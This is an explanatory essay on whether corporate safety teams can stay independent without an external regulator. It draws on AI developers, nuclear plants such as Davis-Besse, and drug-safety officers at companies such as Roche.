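# Can a company's internal safety function stay independent without an external regulator?

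## What independence means and why it might need a regulator

A safety function is the team or committee inside an organisation whose job is to judge risk and object to unsafe decisions. Nuclear operators, drug companies and banks all have one, under names such as safety review committee, drug-safety officer or chief risk officer. So do several frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models), including OpenAI and Anthropic. Safety staff in all these industries are in an awkward position because the company that pays them earns its money from the activity they may want to stop, such as running a reactor, selling a drug or releasing a model.

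A company's safety function is independent if it can reach its own judgement and press it against management's wishes. Some people argue that in older industries this independence rests on an external regulator, meaning a public body with standing legal power to license, inspect or sanction the organisation. Frontier AI developers largely lack such a regulator. If the argument is right, their safety functions are independent only for as long as management allows it. Others answer that a company can protect this independence in its own rules, or that lawsuits and customers already discipline careless developers well enough.

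### The parts of internal independence

A company may grant its safety team some parts of independence and withhold others. The reporting line determines who hears the team's judgement. If the team answers to the head of product, that person can soften a warning before the board reads it. Access to information means that the team can see test results, incident logs and plans without asking permission from the people whose work it checks. Resources include staff, money and time. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to November 2023, told a US Senate subcommittee that in some AI companies the launch date determines how much safety work staff can do beforehand (Toner, 2024, *Written testimony of Helen Toner*).

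Stop authority is the formal power to delay or block a decision, such as a restart or a product release. A safety function without it can only advise. Even where a safety function has stop authority, management or the board may keep the right to go ahead against its judgement, and a decision to do so is an override. The last part of independence is protection from dismissal, which has to cover pay and promotion too, because a manager who cannot dismiss a critic can still hold back the critic's career.

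One weak part can undo the others. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) describes how this worked at OpenAI as of October 2024. A Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and reported to a Safety Advisory Group. The group decided whether to pass a case on to the company's leadership and the board. Leadership then chose what to do, and the board could veto that choice. But the chief executive needed only to consult the board before appointing the advisory group, its membership rotated every year, and the written framework protected nobody from removal. If the team saw a risk and the group did not, the group could recommend doing nothing. The board could therefore veto the chief executive's decisions, but it relied for information on people the chief executive had picked.

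Caputo's remedy comes from American administrative law. Congress designed independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to keep some distance from the president. The Fed's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the Fed funds itself with interest from securities it owns, so it does not have to ask for a budget. Caputo would give an AI developer's safety staff similar protections. The board would ratify their appointment, they would report directly to the board and be protected from removal, and a separate fund would pay for their work whether or not the company grew. He thinks fairly simple changes like these could help a lot. He also concedes that they would slow decisions down and take money from elsewhere, and that American courts have been turning against independent agencies for much the same reasons.

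The analogy is weak in one respect. A statute protects a Fed governor, and a governor fired by the president could go to court, but a company's equivalent protection is a policy or charter that the people it constrains can often rewrite. Caputo acknowledges that some external regulation would still be necessary, and writes that OpenAI's failed attempt to remove its chief executive in November 2023 showed that institutions alone might not be enough.

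### What a regulator adds

An external regulator can have five powers that no company can give to its own staff. It can require the company to hold a licence to operate, and can revoke that licence. It can inspect the company without waiting for a complaint. It can compel the company to hand over documents, including the memo in which a safety officer objected. It can impose sanctions, from fines to orders to shut down. In some industries, it also approves the people who fill certain posts, and the company may have to explain to it why the last holder left, so a chief executive who wants to dismiss a troublesome safety officer may have to justify the decision to the regulator.

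After-the-fact enforcement is a weaker form of outside pressure. Prosecutors, attorneys general or courts act once they suspect harm or deception, and nobody inspects or licenses the company before then. Self-regulation is weaker still, because a company or industry sets and enforces its own rules. Much of it consists of voluntary commitments, which are public promises that the company or industry can legally change or drop. A regulator can also fail to provide outside pressure through regulatory capture, in which it serves the industry it is supposed to police and its powers have little effect in practice.

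### What it costs to honour a stop order

The case for a regulator becomes clearer as a calculation. Suppose that a safety function has told management to delay a release, and that management cares only about money. It will honour the order when

D ≤ f·p·L + R + q·S

where

- D is what the delay costs the firm;
- p is the chance that going ahead causes serious harm;
- L is the size of that harm, to everybody;
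- f is the share of the harm that the firm itself would have to pay for;
- R is the damage to its reputation that it expects from going ahead;
- q is the chance that somebody outside detects the override and punishes it;
- S is the size of the punishment.

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a delay would cost a firm $500 million, while going ahead carries a 2% chance of causing $10 billion in harm, of which the firm would bear 30%. Leaving reputation aside, the firm's expected loss from going ahead is 0.3 × 0.02 × $10 billion, or $60 million. That is far less than the cost of the delay, so the firm overrides its safety function. If a regulator had a 50% chance of detecting the override and would then impose a $1 billion sanction, the expected loss would rise by $500 million to $560 million, and the firm would comply.

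To change the firm's decision, the regulator needs both a large sanction and a high enough chance of detection. If the sanction is still $1 billion but the chance of detection is only one in ten, the total expected loss is $160 million and the firm again overrides the safety function. In this example, the chance of detection must be at least 44% to prevent that. Without any regulator, the safety function would have to persuade management that the chance of harm was about 17% rather than 2%, which would be hard because its evidence is usually incomplete.

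In this example, the expected harm to everybody is only $200 million, so even a firm that had to pay for all of it would prefer to go ahead. The stop order may still have been sensible, since D is the firm's private loss and much of it may be a rival's gain. But a sanction makes a firm obey a bad stop order as readily as a good one, so it does not ensure that the safety function judges risk well.

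A cost of $500 million is modest for the industry. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year. At that rate, $500 million is less than three days of sales, although a company that holds back a new model can still sell its old ones.

A regulator also changes the argument inside the firm before fining anyone. The estimate of p is nearly always disputed. A safety officer may say 2% and a product manager 0.2%, and the product manager may be more persuasive. But q·S does not depend on which of them is right, so the officer can stop arguing about probabilities and point out that an inspector will ask for the memo. This is perhaps the most practical thing a regulator does for a safety function, and it requires almost nothing more from the regulator once managers expect an inspection.

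The other effect is to lower D, the amount a firm loses by waiting. Much of that loss comes from competitors who do not wait. In a September 2026 NPR interview, published by WBOI as *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), Toner described the AI companies as locked in a race and doubted that the public could trust a company to weigh risk properly with a competitor "breathing down their neck". A rule that holds competitors to the same standard removes part of that loss. If $450 million of the $500 million in the example came from customers lost to faster rivals, and the rule held those rivals back too, D would fall to $50 million. The firm's own $60 million exposure would then be enough to make it comply, even without the sanction. A firm's private promise cannot do this, because it binds only that firm.

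### What the calculation leaves out

Real managers do not decide on money alone. An engineer or a physician may refuse to sign off because their professional peers would disown them. Some companies attract staff with a mission, and those staff may resign or protest if the mission looks like a pretence. Loyalty can lead people to defend a colleague who raised an alarm, or to keep quiet for the sake of the team and its leader. The calculation also assumes that the firm acts as a single decision-maker, but a manager whose bonus depends on this year's launch may care very little about a lawsuit that arrives in five years. A company also cannot pay out more than it owns, so f, the share of the harm that it bears, shrinks as the possible harm grows. For the catastrophes that worry AI researchers most, f could be close to zero.

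Even so, the inequality can be used to predict when independence will hold without a regulator. It should hold where delay costs little, where the harm would fall quickly on the firm's own plant or paying customers, and where the public would notice and blame the right company. It should fail when postponing a single decision becomes very expensive. A firm with no regulator that repeatedly accepted costly stop orders would count against the argument. One possible example is OpenAI's decision to hold back a new model in September 2026, which CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. However, that decision followed months of publicity about misbehaving AI agents, which had already raised R.

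### The dispute over AI developers

Toner and Tasha McCauley made the best-known case for the regulator in an invited article in The Economist in May 2024. Both had left OpenAI's board when Sam Altman, the chief executive they had voted to dismiss, returned to his post. They argued that governments must regulate AI companies because self-governance cannot reliably withstand profit incentives. They cited their own experience, Altman's later return to the board, and the departure of senior safety staff. Toner told the Senate that September that her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". Miller (2024), in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, noted that a few weeks after that hearing a new funding round lifted OpenAI's valuation from $86 billion to $157 billion. In the inequality, D grows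 with every such round, while the internal rules stay the same.

OpenAI's new board replied in the same magazine within days. According to Kachwala (2024), in *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*, the board said that a review had found no link between the dismissal and concerns over the pace of AI development, and that it had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. But it agreed with Toner and McCauley that AI needs effective regulation, so the reply disputes the facts of one case and not the general claim. Both accounts come from people with an interest in how the story is told. If the board is right about the facts, the episode is weaker evidence of how companies treat safety warnings, but it is still evidence of whether a board can enforce an unwelcome decision.

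David Sacks rejects the premise. He is a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, and he was the White House's AI and crypto "czar" until earlier in 2026. He holds that companies have a duty to make their own products safe and told them, in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "If you can't control it, then don't do it." His reasoning amounts to a claim that f and R are already large. In a post quoted in ANI's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, he wrote that developers face "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enable a damaging cyberattack, and that the market already punishes models that behave unpredictably. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that Sacks wants product liability to discipline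 developers and opposes an approval process that would supersede it. Constantin also pointed out that the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026, which should raise f for models sold there.

Sacks also objects to the regulator itself. According to Kahn, he argues that models would be held up waiting for approval, that China would not accept the same constraints, and that the idea is a bid for regulatory capture by Anthropic, which could afford to comply when smaller rivals could not. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the charge of regulatory capture by saying that it depends on what the regulation consists of, and that many of the rules his company has backed exempt smaller developers. Kahn replied that restaurants and carmakers compete under safety rules, and that China already has stricter laws than the United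 States on labelling AI-generated content. Sacks does not oppose every rule. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing a Bloomberg interview, reported in *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026) that he would welcome some transparency and audit standards if the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies.

That proviso brings Sacks closer to Toner than the tone of the debate suggests, since she also asks for disclosure, audits and clearer liability. Some developers have already promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access close to that of an employee. Toner worries that these evaluators remain "a little bit at the mercy of the company" unless the law protects them, and she wants government at least to certify them. A larger problem with Sacks's position is that he treats the company as one person who either can or cannot control the technology. The hard case is a company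 whose management wants to go ahead when its safety staff object. Because liability arrives after the harm, the safety staff can point to little beyond a forecast of lawsuits when they object.

It is debatable whether American developers really lack a regulator. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who has since joined OpenAI, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that a 2026 executive order had in practice created a licensing regime in which nobody knew what a company had to do to get a licence. Such power may well stop a release, but it does little for a safety officer, who cannot cite an unwritten standard. Ball has also argued, in Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World*, that developers will shape some of the most important decisions about AI almost by necessity, so their internal governance matters more than most people realise. That can be true whichever side is right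 about regulators.

### Four questions for every case

Arguments like these are hard to settle in the abstract, but older industries and voluntary bodies offer evidence. Four questions let us compare their cases with one another and with the AI developers.

1. Who could overrule the safety function? The answer includes anyone who could dismiss its members, cut its budget or rewrite its rules, since each of these can achieve the same result as an override.
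2. What would overruling it have cost? This covers fines and the loss of a licence, but also resignations, lawsuits and lost customers, which can restrain a firm that has no regulator at all.
3. Would an outsider have learnt of it? Paul Christiano, on joining OpenAI's safety committee in September 2026, asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", as Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, reported. The question is also a caution about the evidence, because overrides that nobody discovered are missing from every historical record.
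4. What happened under pressure? A safety function that has never had to block anything expensive may be strong or merely untested, and its written powers will not tell the two apart.

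## Safety review committees at nuclear plants

Nuclear operators face some of the strongest external regulators in any industry. A company needs a licence to run a reactor, government inspectors work at the site, and the regulator can order a shutdown. American and British law also sets rules for the staff and committees that check safety inside the company. If external regulators help internal safety functions stay independent, safety staff should find it easier to resist management at nuclear plants than almost anywhere else.

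### How American law protects the checkers

The American regulator is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its main rule on the subject is Appendix B to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR), which covers quality assurance, meaning the checking, auditing and inspecting of work that affects safety. The first criterion, reproduced in a set of NRC slides (2009), requires that quality assurance staff have enough "authority and organizational freedom" to identify problems, recommend solutions and verify the results. They must report to managers senior enough to keep them independent of cost and schedule when either conflicts with safety. A separate rule, 10 CFR 50.7, forbids operators from punishing employees for raising safety concerns.

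Operating licences also required two committees. A plant review committee, made up mostly of the station's own managers, advises the plant manager on procedures, modifications and incidents. An off-site committee, with members from headquarters and often from outside the company, also reviews the plant. The NRC originally fixed the committees' membership, quorum and duties in the technical specifications, a binding part of the licence. In the 1990s it let operators move these details into their quality assurance programmes, parts of which they can change without the NRC's prior approval. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, some plants also had to set up an independent safety engineering group, a small team of engineers with no production duties.

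These rules cover the reporting line, access and protection from dismissal, but they give the committees little stop authority. Under the standard licence terms, if the plant committee disagreed with the plant manager, a vice-president and the off-site committee had to be told within a day, but the plant manager still made the decision. The disagreement stayed inside the company unless an NRC inspector read the minutes or somebody complained.

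### The British duty to report a rejection

In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches standard conditions to every nuclear site licence. Licence Condition 13 requires the operator to have a nuclear safety committee, and ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide* (March 2026) gives the full text. The committee needs at least seven members, at least one of them independent of the operator's business. Five members, including an independent one, must attend each meeting. The operator appoints the members, but ONR can refuse anyone it thinks unsuitable. ONR also approves the committee's terms of reference, which the operator cannot then change on its own. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulated nuclear sites before ONR, described such approvals as a way to "freeze" an operator's arrangements and warned that departing from them would be an offence.

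Within 14 days of each meeting, the operator must send ONR a full record of what the committee discussed and advised. If it intends to reject any of that advice, even in part, it must tell ONR as soon as practicable and give its reasons. This duty brings q in the earlier inequality, the chance that an outsider detects an override, close to one. An override carries no automatic penalty, but ONR has other powers it can use if the reasons look poor.

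The committee has no stop authority, and ONR wants to keep it that way. ONR tells its inspectors to check that the committee's terms of reference do not require it to agree, endorse or approve anything, because this could undermine its advisory role. The operator's management and board remain responsible for the decision. They can override the committee, and the British system relies on that override being visible.

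ONR's definition of advice weakens the duty to report rejected advice. A comment counts as advice only if ignoring it could significantly harm nuclear safety or break a licence condition, and the operator can reject any other point without telling ONR. A committee that wanted to avoid a quarrel could therefore record a real worry as a point for consideration, and the duty would not apply, though an attentive inspector might notice the worry in the minutes, which ONR still receives. The minimum of one independent member is also low, since six of the seven members could be employees. But ONR defines independence strictly. Contractors and consultants to the operator do not qualify, and a retired employee cannot be the only independent member.

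A different team, which British operators commonly call their internal regulator, does the detailed checking. Its staff work for the company, but they inspect the site and assess safety submissions separately from the people who wrote them. ONR has a separate guide on this independent challenge. It also expects the safety director to be able to give the board independent advice, so there is more than one way to raise a warning with the company's leaders.

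### How the corrosion at Davis-Besse went unnoticed

Davis-Besse, a reactor near Toledo, Ohio, then owned by FirstEnergy, shows what can go wrong inside such a system. The water that cools its core contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The core sits in a vessel closed by a heavy steel lid, called the reactor vessel head. Sixty-nine metal tubes, called nozzles, pass through the lid, most of them for the machinery that moves the control rods. If a nozzle cracks, water can seep out and evaporate, leaving boric acid that can corrode the lid.

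In March 2002, workers repairing cracked nozzles found a cavity in the head about 6.6 inches long and 4 to 5 inches across at its widest. FENOC's *Confirmatory Action Letter Response* (2002), a root cause report by FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary, reports that the acid had eaten through the structural steel and left only a stainless-steel lining about 0.3 inches thick. During operation, that lining had been holding back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. FENOC concluded that the reactor's pressure boundary would not have been expected to fail in the condition in which workers found it, but the damage had probably been growing undetected for several years.

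Engineers had long wanted to inspect the head properly. In 1993 managers dropped an early proposal to cut inspection openings in the structure around it, because they decided that cameras were good enough. Engineers tried again in May 1994, when all but one of the other plants of the same design had already made the change. In March 1995 the plant engineering manager wanted more evidence that the added assurance was worth $250,000. In 1997 managers postponed the work until the 2000 refuelling outage, and in 1998 they postponed it until the 2002 outage. At a meeting in September 1998 they heard that less than half of the head was accessible. In September 2000 a management group recommended another delay, to the outage after the one in 2002.

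Meanwhile, the leak was leaving traces around the building. Staff had once replaced the filters on the radiation monitors monthly, but by late 2001 they were replacing them every day or two. In July 1999 a laboratory found rust on the filters, and the plant responded that summer by installing four portable air filters to reduce the particles. That November an outside analysis pointed to a small steam leak. During the April 2000 outage, workers used crowbars on rock-hard deposits on the reactor vessel head, and within three weeks the head was back on the vessel.

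### What the internal reviewers did

FENOC later examined how its reviewers had missed all this. The timeline in its *Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002) records that in July 1999 the off-site committee, which FENOC called the company nuclear review board, heard that cleaning would soon become less frequent because levels of Magnaflux, a magnetic powder used to find cracks, were falling. Staff had blamed the powder for the rust. The board apparently accepted this explanation and had little opportunity to check it. People could get near the head only during refuelling outages, and Lew Myers, FENOC's chief operating officer, told NRC officials at a meeting in August 2002 that the board did not usually visit then because the plant was too busy.

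The transcript of that meeting (NRC, 2002) also covers the other reviewers. In 1999 quality assurance staff had told senior managers that the plant investigated its problems poorly, that faults kept recurring and that nobody was tracking trends. "As a senior team we didn't do much with that," Myers said. In 2000 the same department reported that workers had cleaned the head thoroughly. Myers thought it obvious that the person responsible had never gone to look.

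Shortly before the 2000 outage, managers asked the independent safety engineering group, which no longer existed by 2002, whether they could further delay the inspection openings. According to Mario DeStefano, a member of FENOC's investigation team, the group seemed uneasy and asked whether the work could happen sooner, but eventually agreed to the delay. Jack Grobe, the NRC official chairing the meeting where DeStefano described this, remarked that even this group had "a production focus", and DeStefano agreed that it did in this case.

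Managers at Davis-Besse rarely had to override anyone, because the reviewers mostly failed to reach a sound judgement of their own. Managers ignored one general warning from quality assurance, but on the specific question of the reactor head the reviewers either believed what they were told or gave way. The British duty to report rejected advice would probably have caught nothing, because there was no formal advice to reject. A regulator can protect an engineer who objects, but it is much less able to make sure that somebody inspects the equipment.

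In one entry in FENOC's chronology, staff used the absence of a legal requirement to win an argument against more thorough inspection, which complicates the claim that a regulator strengthens the safety function. In March 1994 the regulatory affairs and design engineering departments recommended a more thorough visual inspection of the head at each outage. In April the plant engineering department concluded that the inspection was unnecessary, noting that it was not a commitment to the NRC, that nobody had found such cracks at an American plant and that the available methods were unreliable. FENOC concluded that staff had come to treat the minimum needed to satisfy the regulator as adequate for nuclear safety. It also found that the bonus scheme for senior staff rewarded production more than safety.

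### The inspection that the NRC let the company delay

The regulator also had a chance to shut the plant down. After another operator found dangerous cracks around nozzles at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, the NRC issued a bulletin in August 2001 asking operators about the condition of their own nozzles. NRC staff wanted the most vulnerable plants inspected by the end of the year, but Davis-Besse did not plan to shut down for refuelling until the spring. FENOC's chronology lists seven meetings and calls with the NRC between 24 October and 28 November. During those weeks the NRC prepared an order to shut the reactor down by 31 December. It then accepted a compromise that let the plant run until 16 February 2002, 47 days longer. *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, a critique by advocacy groups, quotes the staff's statement that "sufficient information is available to justify operation" until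 then. *Davis-Besse*, a presentation by the anti-nuclear group Nuclear Information and Resource Service, cites an NRC staff assessment from November 2001 that safety margins had probably shrunk.

Government auditors largely agreed with the critics, who had a stake in the matter. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC should have identified or prevented the corrosion. Inspectors had seen signs of leakage and rust without recognising what they meant, and the NRC inspected FirstEnergy less because it considered the company a good performer. GAO also judged that the NRC had no guidance designed for a decision like the one to allow the delay, did not document its reasoning well, and relied on a risk estimate that was too low and still exceeded the level it normally accepted. The NRC's inspector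 general had reached a harsher conclusion in December 2002, that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the expense of an early shutdown had driven much of the decision. If so, the regulator had also taken D, the company's cost of delay, into account.

An NRC task force concluded that the episode was preventable. A US Energy Department summary, *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, lists failures by the owner, the industry and the NRC, including the NRC's failure to put together information it already had. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* records 51 recommendations, 49 of which senior managers endorsed.

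### What the company paid

After the cavity was discovered, the NRC used its strongest power and barred FirstEnergy from restarting without its approval. It imposed this condition in a letter on 13 March 2002 and reminded the company of it that May (NRC, 2002). Nuclear Engineering International reported that the NRC later rated the finding "red", the most serious of its four colours, and that a special panel listed what the company had to demonstrate before restarting. In early 2003 FirstEnergy hoped to restart that April, but it had to wait until 8 March 2004, more than two years after the shutdown.

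The company later paid more than $5 million in fines, according to the NRC. In 2006 it also agreed to pay $28 million to settle a federal criminal case, after admitting that employees had given the NRC false information. The NRC also took action against individuals, including David Geisen, an employee who contested the action against him before the agency's licensing board.

The fines were small compared with the cost of the shutdown. At an illustrative price of $30 a megawatt-hour, a 900-megawatt plant earns about $650,000 a day. At that rate, the NRC's fine equaled about eight days of output, while the shutdown cost the company roughly two years of it. The NRC's main sanction was its power to withhold permission to restart, and the company had risked it partly to avoid spending $250,000. The potential punishment, S, was very large, but managers seem to have acted as though q and p were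 both close to zero, and for most of the 1990s the NRC gave them little reason to think otherwise.

The NRC also made FirstEnergy change its internal review more thoroughly than the company might have on its own. When it approved the restart, the NRC ordered independent assessments of safety culture. Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station (2005) submitted one based on interviews from November 2004. The NRC reviewed 20 independent assessments of the plant and said in 2009 that it was satisfied. The company's restart panel was a less convincing safeguard. FirstEnergy described it as independent, but it reported to three of the company's executives, and one member had been at Davis-Besse in the early 1990s.

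Davis-Besse is therefore consistent with the case for a regulator. Without the NRC's bulletin, the company might not have inspected every nozzle in 2002, and without the NRC's licensing power, the plant might have reopened within months. But the NRC was most effective after the damage had occurred. It had too little independent knowledge of the plant to notice that the internal reviewers had stopped doing their job.

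### Self-policing through INPO

Some people argue that the nuclear industry polices itself well enough to need less government oversight. Their main example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American operators set up in 1979 after Three Mile Island and which some proposals for an AI industry body use as a model. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers borrowed from other operators visits each plant and watches how people work. INPO then rates the plant and shows the ratings to the chief executives of all the member companies at a private meeting, where a poor rating is embarrassing. A mutual insurer owned by the operators also takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums, so a plant with a poor rating pays more.

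The political scientist Joseph Rees gave the best-known account of the system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the belief, widespread after 1979, that an accident at any plant would threaten them all. In the inequality, every operator therefore had a share in R, the reputational damage from a rival's recklessness, and a reason to police the others. Most electric utilities were also regional monopolies then, so they could tell each other about their mistakes without losing customers to a competitor. AI developers could not easily do the same.

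INPO criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, for years, but on its own it got little change from the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent Philadelphia Electric a letter that blamed its corporate management and called its recovery plan inadequate. The company's chief executive and its president both left within months.

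INPO's defenders can fairly say that it saw the problem early and that its letter identified the cause. The NRC could close a reactor but had no comparable way to tell a board that its executives were the problem. But the timing matters more, because the same criticism had achieved little while the plant was earning money and became very hard to ignore once the reactors were idle and the company needed the NRC's permission to restart them. Rees himself concluded that INPO depended on the NRC as a background threat.

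INPO did not prevent the corrosion at Davis-Besse either. In July 1993 it circulated a report on cracking in nozzles of the kind that later leaked. The plant did not reply until February 1996, and it relied on a study by the owners of similar reactors. That study had assumed that staff would inspect the reactor head at every outage and so would be unlikely to miss a leak for six years.

Outsiders see very little of this work because INPO keeps its reports confidential. That probably makes operators more candid with INPO, but it also prevents the public from knowing when a company has ignored a warning. INPO's report on Davis-Besse became public in November 2002 only because somebody leaked it to the New York Times. In it, INPO warned operators that putting production ahead of safety could be a wider problem in the industry. Ideastream Public Media (2002), reporting on the leak, described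 INPO's reports as a way of encouraging the industry to police itself and "head off tighter federal regulations". If that is a large part of the motive, a weak NRC would leave INPO with less to offer its members.

### When the regulator loses its independence

Japan had a nuclear regulator, but it failed to protect the public from plant operators. In March 2011 a tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. An independent commission set up by the Diet, Japan's parliament, reported in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made. It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and described the relationship as regulatory capture. The regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami that reached the level of the site could cause a total loss of power, but the regulators had not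 made TEPCO act. The main safety agency belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power. A TEPCO engineer who wanted a higher sea wall could hardly have put pressure on managers by warning that the agency would intervene. Japan replaced the agency with a separate authority later in 2012.

The NRC's own independence has come under pressure since 2025. On 23 May that year, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the agency to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to revise its regulations as a whole, with final rules due by November 2026. The order also called for cutting the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that reviews the NRC's safety work, to the legal minimum. In June, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a commissioner and former chair. By statute, the president may remove a commissioner only for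 inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Hanson said he had been given no cause. When much of the federal government shut down in October 2025, the NRC listed work under the order, along with critical health and safety work, as activities it would continue.

Supporters of the order reasonably complain that slow licensing raises the price of nuclear power, and that delay harms health and the climate when coal or gas fills the gap. A deadline for new licences need not weaken inspections at existing plants. The dismissal is harder to reconcile with independence, because the remaining commissioners now have reason to think they could lose their jobs over an unwelcome safety decision. An operator's safety staff face a similar fear inside their own company, and they have relied on the regulator partly because its leaders did not have that fear.

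Federal regulations still require quality assurance staff to be independent of cost and schedule, according to a copy that CustomsMobile last checked for updates on 26 August 2026. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether operators listen to their committees less than they used to. At Davis-Besse, the decline showed in postponed modifications and poorly investigated faults, and after the cavity had appeared, the company needed more than 120 interviews to work out what had happened.

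## The pharmacovigilance officer in drug companies

Pharmacovigilance means monitoring medicines for harm, mainly after they go on sale. Clinical trials are too small to find every side effect. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including at least one case. Regulators therefore rely on reports from doctors and patients once the drug is in ordinary use. Many of those reports go first to the company that sells the drug, which can lose a lot of money if they lead to a new warning or a withdrawal.

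European law makes one named person in each drug company responsible for the system that handles reports of suspected side effects. Inspectors check how well the system works, and the European Commission can fine a company that neglects it. If outside backing makes a safety function more independent, it should help this officer.

### The officer's legal position

Article 104 of *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), the main EU law on medicines for humans, requires any company with a marketing authorisation, the licence to sell a medicine, to have "permanently and continuously at his disposal an appropriately qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance". To get the licence, a company must include proof in its application that it has such a person, according to the legal text published by EU Monitor. Britain kept a similar requirement after leaving the EU.

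The qualified person sets up and maintains the company's system for collecting and assessing reports of side effects. A 2012 Commission regulation requires the company to give this person enough authority to influence how the system performs. Module I of *Good Pharmacovigilance Practices*, the official guidance from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), has a section on the company's duties to the qualified person.

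The company must also keep a master file that describes the system in detail, and hand it over when a regulator asks. SPOT's *Responsible person for pharmacovigilance system*, a Slovenian government guide for businesses, explains that the officer must have access to the file and enough authority to keep it accurate. The directive also requires the company to audit its own system regularly and note the main findings in the file. Each note must stay there until the company has fully corrected the problem, so managers who ignore an audit cannot lawfully hide its main findings from an inspector who reads the file.

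For routine decisions, the officer is in a stronger position than a British nuclear safety committee, whose advice the operator may reject if it gives the regulator its reasons. A drug company must report any serious suspected side effect to the authorities within 15 days, and no sales manager may lawfully hold back a report that meets the legal definition. The officer only has to show that the report qualifies, not that the drug is dangerous.

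The officer's position is weaker on larger questions, such as whether a pattern of reports justifies a new warning, because these leave more room for argument. The officer has no authority to stop sales. Management appoints the officer and must tell the regulators about a new appointment, but it does not need their approval. A company could therefore replace a stubborn officer with a more obliging one, as long as the replacement was qualified.

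### Inspections, findings and fines

Companies take the officer's warnings seriously in large part because of external inspectors. In Britain, inspectors from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) may enter company premises at any reasonable time and examine safety documents, and a magistrate can authorise them to use force. European inspections start with the companies that seem to pose the greatest risk, judged partly by the kind of medicines they sell and how many people take them.

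Inspectors grade each problem as critical, major or minor. The EMA defines a critical finding as a deficiency that harms patients, poses a potential risk to public health or seriously violates the rules, as quoted by the High Court judge Carr (2014) in *Roche v SOS for Health*. The company then proposes corrections, and the inspectors may return to check that it has made them. They share their report with the EMA and other European regulators, who therefore quickly learn of a poor result in another country.

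The Commission can fine a company for serious breaches under Regulation 658/2007, the Penalties Regulation, up to 5% of its EU turnover in the previous business year. Van Bael & Bellis' law firm note *Roche Avoids Sanctions under EU Penalties Regulation* (2017) explains that the regulation covers only centrally approved medicines, which the Commission licenses for the whole EU, and that national penalties remain available. Gaffney's *EMA Investigation into Roche Adverse Event Reporting Failures Finds No New Risks* (2013) reports that a company that keeps breaking the rules can also face a penalty of 2.5% of its daily revenue until it complies.

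Peter De Veene, the qualified person at the Swiss drug company Roche, said in written evidence to the High Court that companies tend to accept inspectors' findings without question, even when a finding goes further than the law requires. He said they hope this will soften the final report. Roche was suing the MHRA and wanted to show how open it had been, so it had a reason to stress this deference. But if De Veene was even roughly right, an officer who tells colleagues that the inspectors will object has a very strong argument.

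### What inspectors found at Roche

De Veene had held his post for about seven months when the MHRA began a routine inspection of Roche's British headquarters in January 2012. The inspectors made three critical findings. Their main concern was Access Solutions, a programme run by Roche's American subsidiary Genentech to help patients and doctors in the United States with insurance and funding for its medicines. Genentech and a contractor, McKesson, had received reports of patients falling ill or dying and had not passed them on.

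The European Medicines Agency (2012) said in a June press release that the company had identified some 80,000 reports, including 15,161 deaths, that nobody had assessed to decide whether the European authorities needed to see them. Many of the patients had cancer, and the programme recorded every death, whatever the cause, so that it could manage insurance payments and deliveries. The 80,000 reports therefore cannot be counted as known side effects. Some of the patients' doctors may also have reported the same cases directly. The inspectors found separate failures in the handling of about 23,000 suspected side effects and about 600 cases from clinical trials.

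Roche later gave a much lower total of 23,000 unreported events, 13,000 of them fatal, according to PharmaTimes' *Roche Kadcyla OK, drugs cleared as safe after EU probe*. It is unclear how this figure relates to the similar one that the EMA had given for the separate failures. By either total, a system meant to detect patterns of harm had lacked a lot of possible evidence.

### Why Roche's own system had not corrected it

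A Roche spokesman, Daniel Grotzky, told the Associated Press that the programme had not sent its reports to the company's safety database and that this "was not intentional" (Cheng, 2012, *Medicine agency*). Roche's safety function therefore lacked access to information. However much authority officers have, they cannot assess reports that never reach them.

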